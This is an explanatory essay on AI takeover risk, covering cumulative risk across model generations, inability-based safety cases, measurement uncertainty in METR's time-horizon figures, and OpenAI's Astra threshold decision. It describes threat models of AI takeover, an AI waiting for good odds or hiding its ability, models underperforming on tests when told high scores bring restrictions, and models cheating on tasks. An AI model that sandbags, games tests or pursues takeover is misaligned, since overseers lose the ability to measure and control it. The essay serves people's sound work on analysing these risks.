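Even if an AI tries to take over, "could succeed" covers a range of probabilities. Suppose developers build five generations of AI, each with a 10% chance of trying and each more likely than the last to succeed if it tries.

| Generation | Chance of success if it tries | Total risk of takeover so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 3.5% |
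| 4 | 40% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 14.7% |

Any threshold for when AI gains the ability to take over is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. If the threshold is a better-than-even chance of success, AI crosses it between the fourth and fifth generations, by which time people have already run half of the total risk. If the threshold is a 10% chance, people are relying on the second generation's good behaviour, even though a takeover attempt by that generation would probably fail.

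Early attempts would probably fail. If people permanently stopped development after any failed attempt, the total risk in this example would fall from 14.7% to about 11.2%. Much of the risk remains because a later generation might be the first to try. AIs that wait for good odds would give even less warning. The lack of a single moment therefore weakens the claim that everything depends on one test, but people could still face an AI that would probably win.

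An AI's chance of taking over also depends on where people use it. The Safety Report lists three factors that affect the risk: how critical the systems the AI works with are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same model might have almost no chance in a closed laboratory and a substantial one after a government had connected it to power grids, banks and its own computer centres. An existing model could therefore gain the ability to take over through a series of purchasing decisions, and lose it if people withdrew its access in time. The Singapore Consensus points out that people could also deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous AIs.

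### Arguing that an AI could not do it

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The simplest kind for an AI is based on inability, meaning that the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Its developers would work out which abilities it would need to cause one, test whether it has them, and allow for the possibility that the tests missed something. They would have to repeat this work whenever they improved the AI or gave it more access.

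Such a case holds whether or not the AI is scheming. If RAND is right that extinction requires several abilities at once, developers might only have to show that one is missing. But abilities can substitute for one another. For example, an AI that couldn't control machinery might persuade people to operate it.

Tests can also understate what an AI can do. In some experiments described in the Safety Report, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Such underperformance is harder to rule out when models can recognise tests. Even when a model is trying to succeed, tests can miss rare successes. An AI that fails at a necessary step in 100 independent trials might still succeed 3% of the time, because an AI with that success rate would fail all 100 trials about 5% of the time. At that rate, a thousand copies that each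 tried once would succeed about 30 times.

Relying on an argument that an AI is too weak to take over is itself a critical try whenever a mistake would be fatal. If an AI gained the ability to take over and chose not to use it, nothing visible would happen, so the first critical try could pass unnoticed. Its developers might even count the absence of a takeover attempt as further evidence that the AI had been too weak.

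### How well anyone can measure it

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how uncertain measurements of ability have become. In June 2026, METR put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

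How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves 40 properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if testers leave out the tasks where it cheated. Its time horizon could therefore be less than 20 hours, more than 20 or exactly 20.

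The right score depends on what people want to know. An employer who wants the work done should count cheating as failure. But someone worried about takeover might consider the cheating more important than the task, since finding a way around the rules is one of the skills a dangerous AI would need.

The highest of METR's figures is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, this range covers about a year and a half of progress. Time horizons don't measure takeover ability directly, so takeover ability is presumably more uncertain.

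OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had this ability, but could no longer rely on Astra lacking it. On 1 September it formally placed Astra at that level, and two days later it began to release the model to a limited set of customers, with restrictions on its hacking abilities. OpenAI had set a threshold in advance and recognised, at least approximately, when a model reached it, but then relied on other safeguards to release the model.

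Hacking is only one of the abilities an AI would need to take over, and probably one of the easier ones to test. Governments are less able than companies to judge any of these abilities because, as the Safety Report notes, much of the evidence is private. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for better evidence could leave society vulnerable, but acting without it could lead to useless or harmful policies.

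A government that wanted to stop before any AI became able to take over would therefore need a wide margin. If its estimates could be wrong by a year and a half of progress, it would have to stop when it still estimated that the danger was a year and a half away. It would often stop AIs that could not have taken over, and the companies that built them would have test results to support their complaints.
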